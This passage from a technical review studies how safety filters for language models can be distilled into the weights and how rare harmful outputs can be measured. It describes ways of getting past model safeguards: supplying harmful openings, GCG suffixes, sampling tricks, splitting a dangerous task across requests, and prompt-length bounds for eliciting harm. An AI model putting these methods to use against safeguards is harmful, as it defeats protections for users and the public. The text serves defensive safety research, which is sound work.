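Two students might each give a certain harmful opening a probability of 10^−12, but after it one always stops and apologises while the other always completes the instructions. If they agree on everything else, their forward KL divergence from the target is exactly the same, because the filter rejects both answers. The difference is harmless as long as the student has to write the opening itself, but it matters a great deal if the user can supply the opening, as some programming interfaces allow and anyone with the weights can do.

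The softened target used in reverse KL training is defined after every opening, but it does not help here either. Its next-token rule has the same form, with V replaced by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. If the filter rejects every continuation of a harmful opening, this average is the same after every token and cancels out, which leaves a(t | x). The target after such an opening is therefore identical to the base model, and a student that has learned to apologise there is further from the target than one that has not. A graded score could change this by rating a harmful answer that breaks off early above a complete one.

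A run-time filter still works when the answer already has a harmful opening. It rejects every continuation, and a system that declines to answer after a fixed number of rejections returns nothing harmful.

### Safety training that changes mainly the first tokens

Ordinary safety training shows the same weakness. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called it shallow safety alignment, meaning that training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer and leaves the rest close to the base model. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma chat model with their base models on 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

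Most of the protection came from the opening words of a refusal. Without safety training, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how refusals continue, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by getting the model to start with a refusal.

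The chat models differed most from their base models in the first few tokens of harmful answers, and much less later on. Accordingly, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer made the Llama chat model produce harmful output for 42% of the instructions, and supplying 40 tokens did so for 57%. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to zero but does not change the probabilities of later tokens. The model then has zero probability of producing the complete harmful answer on its own, but it will write the rest if someone supplies the first token.

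Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that this is the best solution to the usual training objective rather than a result of poor training. That objective minimises average harm plus a penalty for moving away from the base model, so it is the classifier-as-reward method in different notation. Young tracks the expected harm of an answer as each token is added. For a two-grade filter, this is 1 minus the probability that the filter will accept the answer if the student completes it. The gradient at each position depends on how strongly the choice of the next token affects the expected harm. Past the point where the harm is settled, which Young calls the harm horizon, no choice affects it and the gradient is zero.

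Because all positions share the same weights, training on early tokens can still change the model's output at later positions. Young proves that such changes are uncorrelated with expected harm and predicts that they will not make the model better at recovering. The prediction doesn't follow from the proof, because once harm is certain, expected harm is constant, and a constant is uncorrelated with everything, including a greater tendency to apologise. Experiments are needed to determine whether refusals spread to later positions through the shared weights.

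*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation for fine-tuning on refusals. After the first few words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the next ones well, so they produce little gradient. The proof assumes the model gives these later words probabilities close to 1. In the paper's measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first positions but reached only about 0.5, which the paper treats as a softer version of the assumption.

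Distilling a filter does not require this assumption. The accepted refusals come from the base model, and once V reaches 1, the target's next-token probabilities equal the base model's. The average gradient on the later tokens is then exactly zero at the start of training, however uncertain the predictions are. Distilling a filter is therefore a purer case of shallow training than training on the human-written refusals that developers often use.

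Letting the student write its own training answers does not fix the problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that on-policy training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already generates. This helped in that paper's experiments, because safety-trained models seldom produced the harmful behaviour that training would have rewarded. But a student that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom gets partway through a harmful answer, so it has few chances to learn to stop there.

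Preference training such as DPO reaches later tokens more directly because the bad answer is part of the training data. But *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that what distinguishes preferred responses is often concentrated in their first tokens. The order of training can partly offset this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly staged and standard DPO suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression on the paper's scale was 9.0 with staged DPO and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models also better resisted continuing partly written harmful answers. A developer with a filter could build similar training pairs from responses the filter accepts and rejects, but suppressing one recorded harmful response does not determine what the student writes instead.

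### Training on recoveries

A more direct remedy is to train the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they drew an example for training, they placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They applied the loss only to the refusal, so the model learned to stop without learning to write the harmful part. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

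They tested the resulting model against three kinds of attack. The first supplies the beginning of a harmful answer. The second uses GCG, the suffix search from the RePULSe experiments. The third tries many sampling settings. The attack success rate in the table is the share of test instructions that led to harmful output.

| Attack and test set | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
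| Opening of 5 harmful tokens, HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Opening of 40 harmful tokens, HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The last four rows are evidence that refusal can generalise, since training included neither suffixes nor unusual sampling settings. Both attacks work largely by getting the model past its usual refusal opening, so they were good candidates for this generalisation. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate in a standard comparison falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further training on harmful examples could still undo the protection, and GCG still succeeded on almost one instruction in five.

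A developer can't get examples of recovery from a partly written harmful answer by filtering the base model's output. An answer that gives two steps of a dangerous procedure and then apologises still contains those steps, so a careful filter would reject it. The filtered distribution is therefore undefined after such an opening, and the developer has to decide what the student should do there and add that as a second target in recovery training.

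Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage could turn the rest of an answer harmful even when it was placed well inside a refusal rather than at the beginning. To counter this, they try the passage at several positions, select the one from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and train the model to return to the refusal. This training made the models more robust to such passages and was competitive with other defences against supplied openings and several common jailbreaks.

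Young analyses a general version of the idea, in which training penalises the model at every position of a harmful answer for failing to begin a recovery. In the optimal solution, a penalty of c nats multiplies the odds of recovering by exp(c). If the base model has a 0.01% chance of recovering, a penalty of 10 nats raises it to 69% and one of 14 nats to 99%. A penalty that weakens along the answer soon loses its effect. If a 10-nat penalty shrinks by a tenth with each token, it is down to 1.35 nats by the twentieth, where the chance of recovery is only 0.04%. The calculation assumes that training can set the probabilities after each harmful opening separately, which a finite network can do only approximately. Young also warns that a model may recover well on its training prompts and poorly on new ones, which brings back the problem of the slice.

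Recovery training may draw on information the model already has. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's internal activity at those tokens. The further an answer had gone, the more clearly this activity distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. Activity at the answer's ordinary tokens distinguished them much less clearly. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when its internal activity contains information that the answer is harmful.

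### Whether some prompt can always elicit the harm

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. A student model with a softmax output always gives harmful answers some probability, so the argument would apply to filter distillation with either direction of KL divergence.

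The argument treats the model as a mixture of two text sources, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved. Let ω be the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The ill-behaved source stays bad, on average, after every possible prompt.
- Text from the ill-behaved source remains distinguishable from text by the other source. However much of it has gone before, the next sentence adds more than κ nats of evidence, on average, about which source is writing.

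The attacker's prompt consists of text typical of the ill-behaved source. Each sentence raises the log-odds of that source by at least κ on average, as in Bayesian updating, until it dominates the model's predictions. A prompt of

(log(1/ω) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / κ

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bound that the first assumption places on the ill-behaved source.

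Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/ω) is 18 to 30 and κ is 5 to 20. If log(1/ω) is 24, κ is 10 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives a length of three sentences. If distillation then divided ω by ten million without changing κ, the attacker would need about 1.6 more sentences. The length grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so the result is discouraging for any method that only makes harm rarer. Wolf and colleagues also suspect that safety training raises κ while it lowers ω, because their estimate of κ was about five times higher for a safety-trained model than for its untuned counterpart.

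The test used Llama 2 13B Chat and a copy fine-tuned to display disagreeable behaviour, which stood in for the ill-behaved source. Prompts sampled from the copy made the chat model disagreeable after roughly three sentences, as the fitted values predicted. A standard safety instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. The copy is only a proxy, because nobody knows how to extract such a source from a real model, or whether one exists.

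A more basic objection to the first assumption is that a model can have a nonzero probability of harm without containing a source that stays bad. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to any prompt with probability one in a million and otherwise refuses. No prompt can raise that probability, and the theorem does not apply because one harmful answer is no sign that another will follow. Real language models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text, as in Lyu and colleagues' results. Recovery training weakens this tendency, so it could undermine the assumption, although nobody can check that it has done so for every prompt.

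Two other impossibility arguments rest on different assumptions. Part of the proof in *Mission Impossible* (2024) calculates what share of all possible distributions over answers gives the harmful ones more than a set total probability. If 100 of 1,000 possible answers are harmful, a random distribution almost certainly gives them more than 1% in total. But training does not produce a random distribution, and safety training is meant to produce one of the exceptions. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) assumes that the model's behaviour is a real-analytic function of its input, which is a very strong form of smoothness. If such a function follows one rule exactly on a small open region of harmful inputs, it must follow that rule throughout the connected region around it, including on benign inputs that call for a different rule. Under this assumption, the model cannot follow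 both rules exactly, but it could still approximate both very closely, since a smooth curve can stay within a billionth of 0 on one side and of 1 on the other.

### Attacks on the filter

Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to best-of-n sampling with a scorer that always ranks the answers correctly. The attacker then needs only log(n)/κ more sentences, which is 0.28 of a sentence when n = 16 and κ = 10.

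A filter protects better if it can decline to answer instead of returning its best draw. Suppose it misses one harmful answer in 1,000 and the system gives up after 16 rejections. Even if a prompt makes every draw harmful, the system returns a harmful answer at most 1.6% of the time, while an unfiltered student that is just as likely to produce harmful answers would return one every time. To do better, the attacker has to find harmful answers that the filter misses more often, or keep trying.

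Redwood's contractors found such answers in under an hour. More recently, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured the effect of a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content. Attacks succeeded on 14.7% of the harmful behaviours tested when the language model was undefended and on 1.3% when it was guarded. When the guard was combined with six other defences, none of 300 attempts succeeded, which the paper reports as the result of a limited search and explicitly not as a rate of zero. Without the guard, the other six defences let through 6.3%.

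A filter that checks single answers cannot detect the harm when an attacker divides a dangerous task into several requests, each of which has a harmless answer. *TwinGate* (2026) proposes a defence that compares each request with earlier ones, but the paper acknowledges that the first piece will pass because there is nothing to compare it with. A student distilled from a single-answer filter inherits its weakness, because the harmless-looking pieces are among the accepted answers that the student learns to give.

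## Measuring harmful outputs that are too rare to sample

To show that a student is as safe as its filter, a developer has to compare how often each returns a harmful answer. On ordinary prompts, both rates may be so low that a normal test finds no harmful answers from either. What the result can prove then depends on the size of the test.

### How many clean answers a claim needs

Suppose a developer draws n independent answers from the student, each to a fresh prompt, and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is q, the chance of this result is (1−q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on q, which is approximately −log(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Three hundred answers with no harmful ones therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such answers.

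A good student can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one harmful answer in two million, a sample of three million answers still has a 78% chance of including at least one. A single harmful answer raises the upper limit to 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 4.7 million answers in total to bring it down to one in a million. Telling two low rates apart takes even more answers. If the filtered system gives one harmful answer per million and the student gives two, a test needs about 24 million answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

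The 3/n rule also assumes that the sampled answers are independent. Sampling 3,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts gives three million answers, but if a type of request makes up one in 1,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that none of the prompts are of that type. In that case, the test provides no direct evidence about that type.

The answers must also be judged, and at this scale software has to do most of the judging. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will flag about 3,000 of the three million, while a true rate of one in a million adds only three harmful ones. People can read 3,000 flagged answers, so false alarms are manageable, but missed harm is a worse problem. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, whatever their kind, the developer needs 3.75 million clean verdicts instead of three million. If it always misses one kind of harmful answer, no number of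 clean verdicts can rule that kind out.

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a candidate model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations to predict how often it would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 30 in a million. For one known behaviour, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which the 3/n rule does not account for.

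### Many attempts at the same request

Rates this low matter because people use models so often. If each answer has probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1−q)^k. When q is one in 10,000, a benchmark that draws one answer to each of 313 prompts has a 3% chance of finding any harm. Someone who sends the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer, and a 95% chance after 30,000 attempts.

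In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

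A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way as harmful answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers, that alone would produce a figure of about 18%. The much higher figures for other models are harder to attribute to false alarms, but a person still needs to check the flagged answers behind any result of the form "at least one harmful answer in 10,000".

### Forecasting the worst prompts

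An attacker can also vary the prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how dangerous the worst of many prompts would be. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a failed attack is informative by this measure, because a prompt that works 1% of the time is a worse sign than one that works once in a billion.

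In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The target output was one fixed sentence that gave the answer, so the researchers could calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, without sampling.

To extrapolate, the method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log of the largest probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation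 probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.8, or one in 60, for 100,000.

The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that fell outside a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the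 line through the top ten scores.

Forecasting a single fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, the highest success rate for any prompt was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of these cases.

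Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores is noisy and that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. They also assume that prompts in use resemble those in the test, but real attackers adapt to the model. A distilled student is likely to present two more problems. With 100 samples per prompt, most elicitation probabilities below 1% are recorded as zero, which gives a score of minus infinity, so a very safe student may not have ten usable scores. Its failures may also be concentrated in a small group of prompts that training hardly covered. If that group makes up one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of them, and the other prompts' scores may not reveal the risk.

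### Estimating a probability without waiting for the event

Another approach is to estimate the small probability that a model's output has some property, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs, using far fewer samples than it would take to observe such an output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) first posed this problem for language models, though earlier work had considered it for image classifiers.

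Importance sampling, the first of the two approaches compared, draws inputs from a second distribution chosen to make the event common, then corrects for the higher frequency. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the second distribution than the original, it counts as one thousandth of a hit whenever it triggers the event. One version adjusted each input token separately, using gradients to find tokens that made the event more likely. The other, which borrowed from the suffix search GCG, took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that trigger the event only when they appear together.

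Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the internal activations just before the output, and estimates how often such activations would produce the event. It doesn't need to find an input that triggers the event. The better version split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The simpler version fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

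Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, given random strings of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could make about 65,000 model calls. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

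| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling had the lowest loss at every model size, and its random-walk version did best in the largest model. But even these losses are about as large as those from consistently overestimating the probability tenfold. They also somewhat understate the error a developer would face, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.

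Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, so it can fail wherever an adversarial search would. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, and RePULSe's search for low-reward answers uses similar reweighting. Activation extrapolation needs no examples, so it could in principle reveal risks that no search has found.

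Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same small models. They point out that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as exactly zero, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test. Their method sets increasingly strict thresholds on the activations and multiplies the estimated chances of passing each one. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate.

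Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to complete answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens refusal, sampled answers from that version, and reweighted them by their probability under the original model. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. They could check the estimates only on requests where 10,000 direct samples had produced some harmful answers. For other requests, the method gave estimates as low as 5 × 10^−12, which nobody has verified. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) had the same difficulty checking its estimates and relied mainly on tests of whether particular tokens appear in the output, because the true probabilities of those tokens are easier to establish than those of realistic failures.

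A developer who has distilled a filter already has an unsafe version of the student, the base model, and can estimate how often the student gives harmful answers by sampling them from the base model and comparing the two models' probabilities for each. Suppose 100 of 10,000 base model answers are harmful, and the student is, on average, one ten-thousandth as likely to give them. The student's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, and the estimate takes 10,000 samples instead of millions. The method requires access to both models' probabilities, and a few answers with large ratios of student to base model probability can dominate the result. It can also miss harmful answers that the student gives much more often than the base model does, so a low estimate is weaker evidence of safety than three million harmless answers from the student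 would be.

### A fair comparison of student and filter

A fair test would give the same prompts to three systems: the base model alone, the base model with its filter, and the student. Comparing the first two shows how much protection there was to preserve. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the probability of a rare failure is meaningful only for a specified distribution of prompts. They measured runaway and repetitive answers, but the point applies equally to harmful ones. The test should therefore report separate results for ordinary requests, plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, using prompts that the developer kept out of training.

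The test set should also include several wordings of each harmful request. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase their requests, without designing the paraphrases as attacks, the estimated probability of harm often shifted by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 paraphrases.

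The same judge should score all three systems, and it should not be the filter used in training. If the filter were the judge, harm that it misses would go uncounted, as could have happened in the *ThinkSafe* and RePULSe tests, and a system that returns only answers the filter accepts would always score zero harm. A different classifier may still miss some of the same harm, so the developer should have people read the flagged answers and measure how many known harmful answers the judge catches, including some that the filter accepted.

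The results should include both the rate per answer and the share of prompts that yield harm within a given number of attempts, because neither determines the other. Imagine two students that each give a harmful answer once in 1,000 on average. One does so at random on every prompt, and the other always does so on one prompt in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts at each prompt, the first has produced harm on 63% of prompts and the second on 0.1%. If c of n sampled answers to a prompt are harmful, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one harmful answer is

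1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One set of samples therefore gives the result for every number of attempts up to n. For the filtered system, one attempt means one request by the user, however many answers the system draws before replying.

The developer should also report how often each system refuses harmless requests, since otherwise a student that refuses everything would rank as safest. A fixed set of jailbreaks can also favour one system. For example, jailbreaks found by an automated search against the base model may fail against the student merely because its weights have changed. The developer should therefore also run new searches against the student and the filtered system, with the same number of queries for each.

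## Experiments on models distilled for safety

There appears to be no published experiment that distils a best-of-N safety filter into a language model and then compares the filtered system with the student where harm is very rare. The available studies distil other things:

- A filter's selections. Gallego (2023), in *Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data*, had a model revise its own answers and fine-tuned it on the revisions that a classifier accepted. ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, fine-tunes a reasoning model on those of its own answers that a guard model accepted.
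- Safe answers from a larger model. Lee and colleagues tested several students trained this way for comparison with ThinkSafe.
- The same model under safer conditions. In Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student with an added instruction to refuse. In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the teacher receives the plain harmful request and the student receives it disguised as a jailbreak. In Li, An and colleagues (2026), *SafeSteer*, the teacher is a copy whose internal activations the researchers have shifted towards refusal.

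The studies in the last group produce the training target with an added instruction rather than a filter. Like a filter, the instruction is a protection applied at run time, so these studies still test whether such protection can be moved into the weights.

### A student compared with its run-time procedure

Gallego's study is old and small, but it reports results for both a run-time procedure and a student trained on that procedure's output. It used two sizes of Stable Beluga. Each model answered harmful requests, critiqued its own answers and then rewrote them. In one version of the training data, an acceptance step kept only the rewritten answers that gpt-3.5-turbo labelled safe. The student trained on answers to 478 prompts. The score is the share of test answers labelled safe, again by gpt-3.5-turbo.

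| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| With a safety instruction at run time | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| With critique and revision at run time | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Student trained without the acceptance step | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Student trained with the acceptance step | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The third and fourth rows compare the same procedure before and after distillation. The smaller student kept 88% of the improvement and the larger one 96%. The test set may have had only about 40 prompts, since the collection Gallego used has 520 in all. If so, the smaller student's loss amounts to three answers.

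Adding the acceptance step raised the smaller student's score from 0.65 to 0.90, so the student was able to learn from the classifier's selections. More than a quarter of the run-time revisions on the test prompts were unsafe, so harm was common enough to give forward KL training a strong signal. Gallego calls the loss reverse KL, but it is forward KL in the terms used here.

Gallego did not test the acceptance step at run time. A system that returned only accepted revisions would score close to 1, because the same classifier accepts the revisions and grades the answers. A run-time filter using this classifier would have stopped about one in ten of the student's answers.

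A student can also do better than the procedure it learned from. In another of Gallego's experiments, Mistral-Instruct-7B had to write news stories without naming people. The base model's stories contained 4.40 names on average. Critique and revision at run time lowered this to 1.00, the student trained without acceptance averaged 0.50, and the student trained with it averaged 0.35. The students possibly did better because the successful revisions followed an easily learned pattern, while the failures were irregular. But the students' stories still contained names, and these averages give no information about rare failures.

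### Answers accepted by a guard model

Lee and colleagues applied ThinkSafe, with its added instruction to refuse, to seven reasoning models. Four are from the Qwen3 family, and three are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Before | After ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68% | 40% |
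| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 57% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52% | 27% |

Within each family, the larger models benefited more. This fits a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge: the model must already be able to recognise and refuse harmful requests, because the instruction can bring out that ability but cannot create it.

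Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how far the instruction can shift the target. Let w be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of an accepted answer. If w were the same for every accepted answer, filtering would give the same distribution with or without the instruction. In general, the KL divergence between the two filtered distributions is at most log(1 + V), where V is the variance of w over the accepted answers divided by the square of its mean. Suppose half of the accepted answers to a request are refusals and half are cautious partial replies, and the instruction changes the split to 90% and 10%. Then V is 0.64, the limit is 0.49 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.37 nats.

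Lee and colleagues also tested using the guard model's score as a reward instead. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO lowered the combined measure of harmful answers and needless refusals from 48.2% to 37.0% in 21.3 hours. ThinkSafe lowered it to 29.7% in about three hours, including data generation.

ThinkSafe's advantage over GRPO seems to come mainly from its instruction, which supplied refusals that the GRPO student had to discover by itself. Reverse KL training is also slow to make an unlikely answer more likely. A third student learned on-policy from a copy of the model that had the same instruction and reached 28.9%, close to ThinkSafe's result. The comparison therefore does not show that fine-tuning on accepted answers is generally better than using the classifier as a reward.

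Results may also depend on how many of the weights the developer trains. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. When Fu and colleagues repeated ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B while updating all the weights, the model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35.7% to 0.8%, but its refusal rate on WildBenign, the harmless part of WildJailbreak, rose from 0.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also differed in batch size and evaluation settings, so LoRA may explain only part of the difference in results.

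### Safe training answers that made students less safe

SafeChain, an earlier method, trains a student model on reasoning and answers from a much larger DeepSeek model. It keeps a prompt only if a guard model accepts all five of the teacher's sampled answers, and trains on one of them. Although every training answer had passed this filter, the training often made the student more harmful in Lee and colleagues' tests. The table shows the share of StrongREJECT requests that received a harmful answer.

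| Model | Before | After SafeChain | After ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% | 72.8% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 57.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 41.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 0.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 41.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 26.5% |

Fu and colleagues found the same effect when they trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, where the rate rose from 5.3% to 19.6%. But their version of SafeChain lowered harm in the smaller models. On Qwen3-0.6B, the rate fell from 61.9% to 42.1%.

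The forward KL limit implies that if 39% of the student's answers to these requests would fail the filter, its average gap from the filtered target is at least −log(0.61), or 0.49 nats. This assumes that the test sampled from the student's full distribution and that the guard judged test and training answers the same way. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory. It shows that training on accepted answers provides no protection on prompts where the student fails to reproduce them.

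Several things could have caused the loss. The rule that all five answers must pass removes many of the prompts with the strongest signal. Further fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier safety training, even when the new answers are harmless, and Qwen3-8B had more of that safety to lose than the others. After SafeChain training, all the models answered at least 39% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully, whether they had started above or below that level. The training seems to have replaced part of the models' previous behaviour instead of adding protection to it.

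Training on another model's answers does not by itself explain the failure. The STAR-1 method trains on 1,000 examples in which a larger model reasons explicitly about safety policies. It lowered Qwen3-8B's rate on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 1.3%. On R1-Distill-8B, it scored 13.6% on the combined measure, better than ThinkSafe's 19.1%, but the trained model refused 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which superficially resemble harmful ones. Lee and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-1.5B on refusals and answers generated by Qwen3-1.7B, which improved the combined measure by 14.3 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B trained on R1-Distill-1.5B's data, however, lost 22.6 points on reasoning benchmarks.

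The reasoning that precedes a refusal can also affect what the student learns, though the effect depends on the model. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the harmless examples, the combined measure for R1-Distill-8B worsened from 19.1% to 33.7%. They suspect that having to reason before only some answers made the model unstable. On Qwen3-0.6B, the same change improved the measure slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

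Preference training can similarly make a model less safe. As a baseline for SafeSteer, Li and colleagues trained models with DPO on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences. The average attack success rate over seven benchmarks, measured as the share of requests answered harmfully, rose from 3.8% to 15.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 4.6% to 8.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 2.9% to 1.7% for Qwen3-4B. Because the training data was mixed, these results don't isolate the effect of the safety preferences, but they do show that including such preferences doesn't guarantee a safer model.

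### The same model as a safer teacher

Fu and colleagues' method, OPSA, trains the student on its own answers instead of fixed ones. The student answers each prompt without an added instruction. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same partial answers, along with an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and to help if it is harmless. At every token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the copy's, using an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

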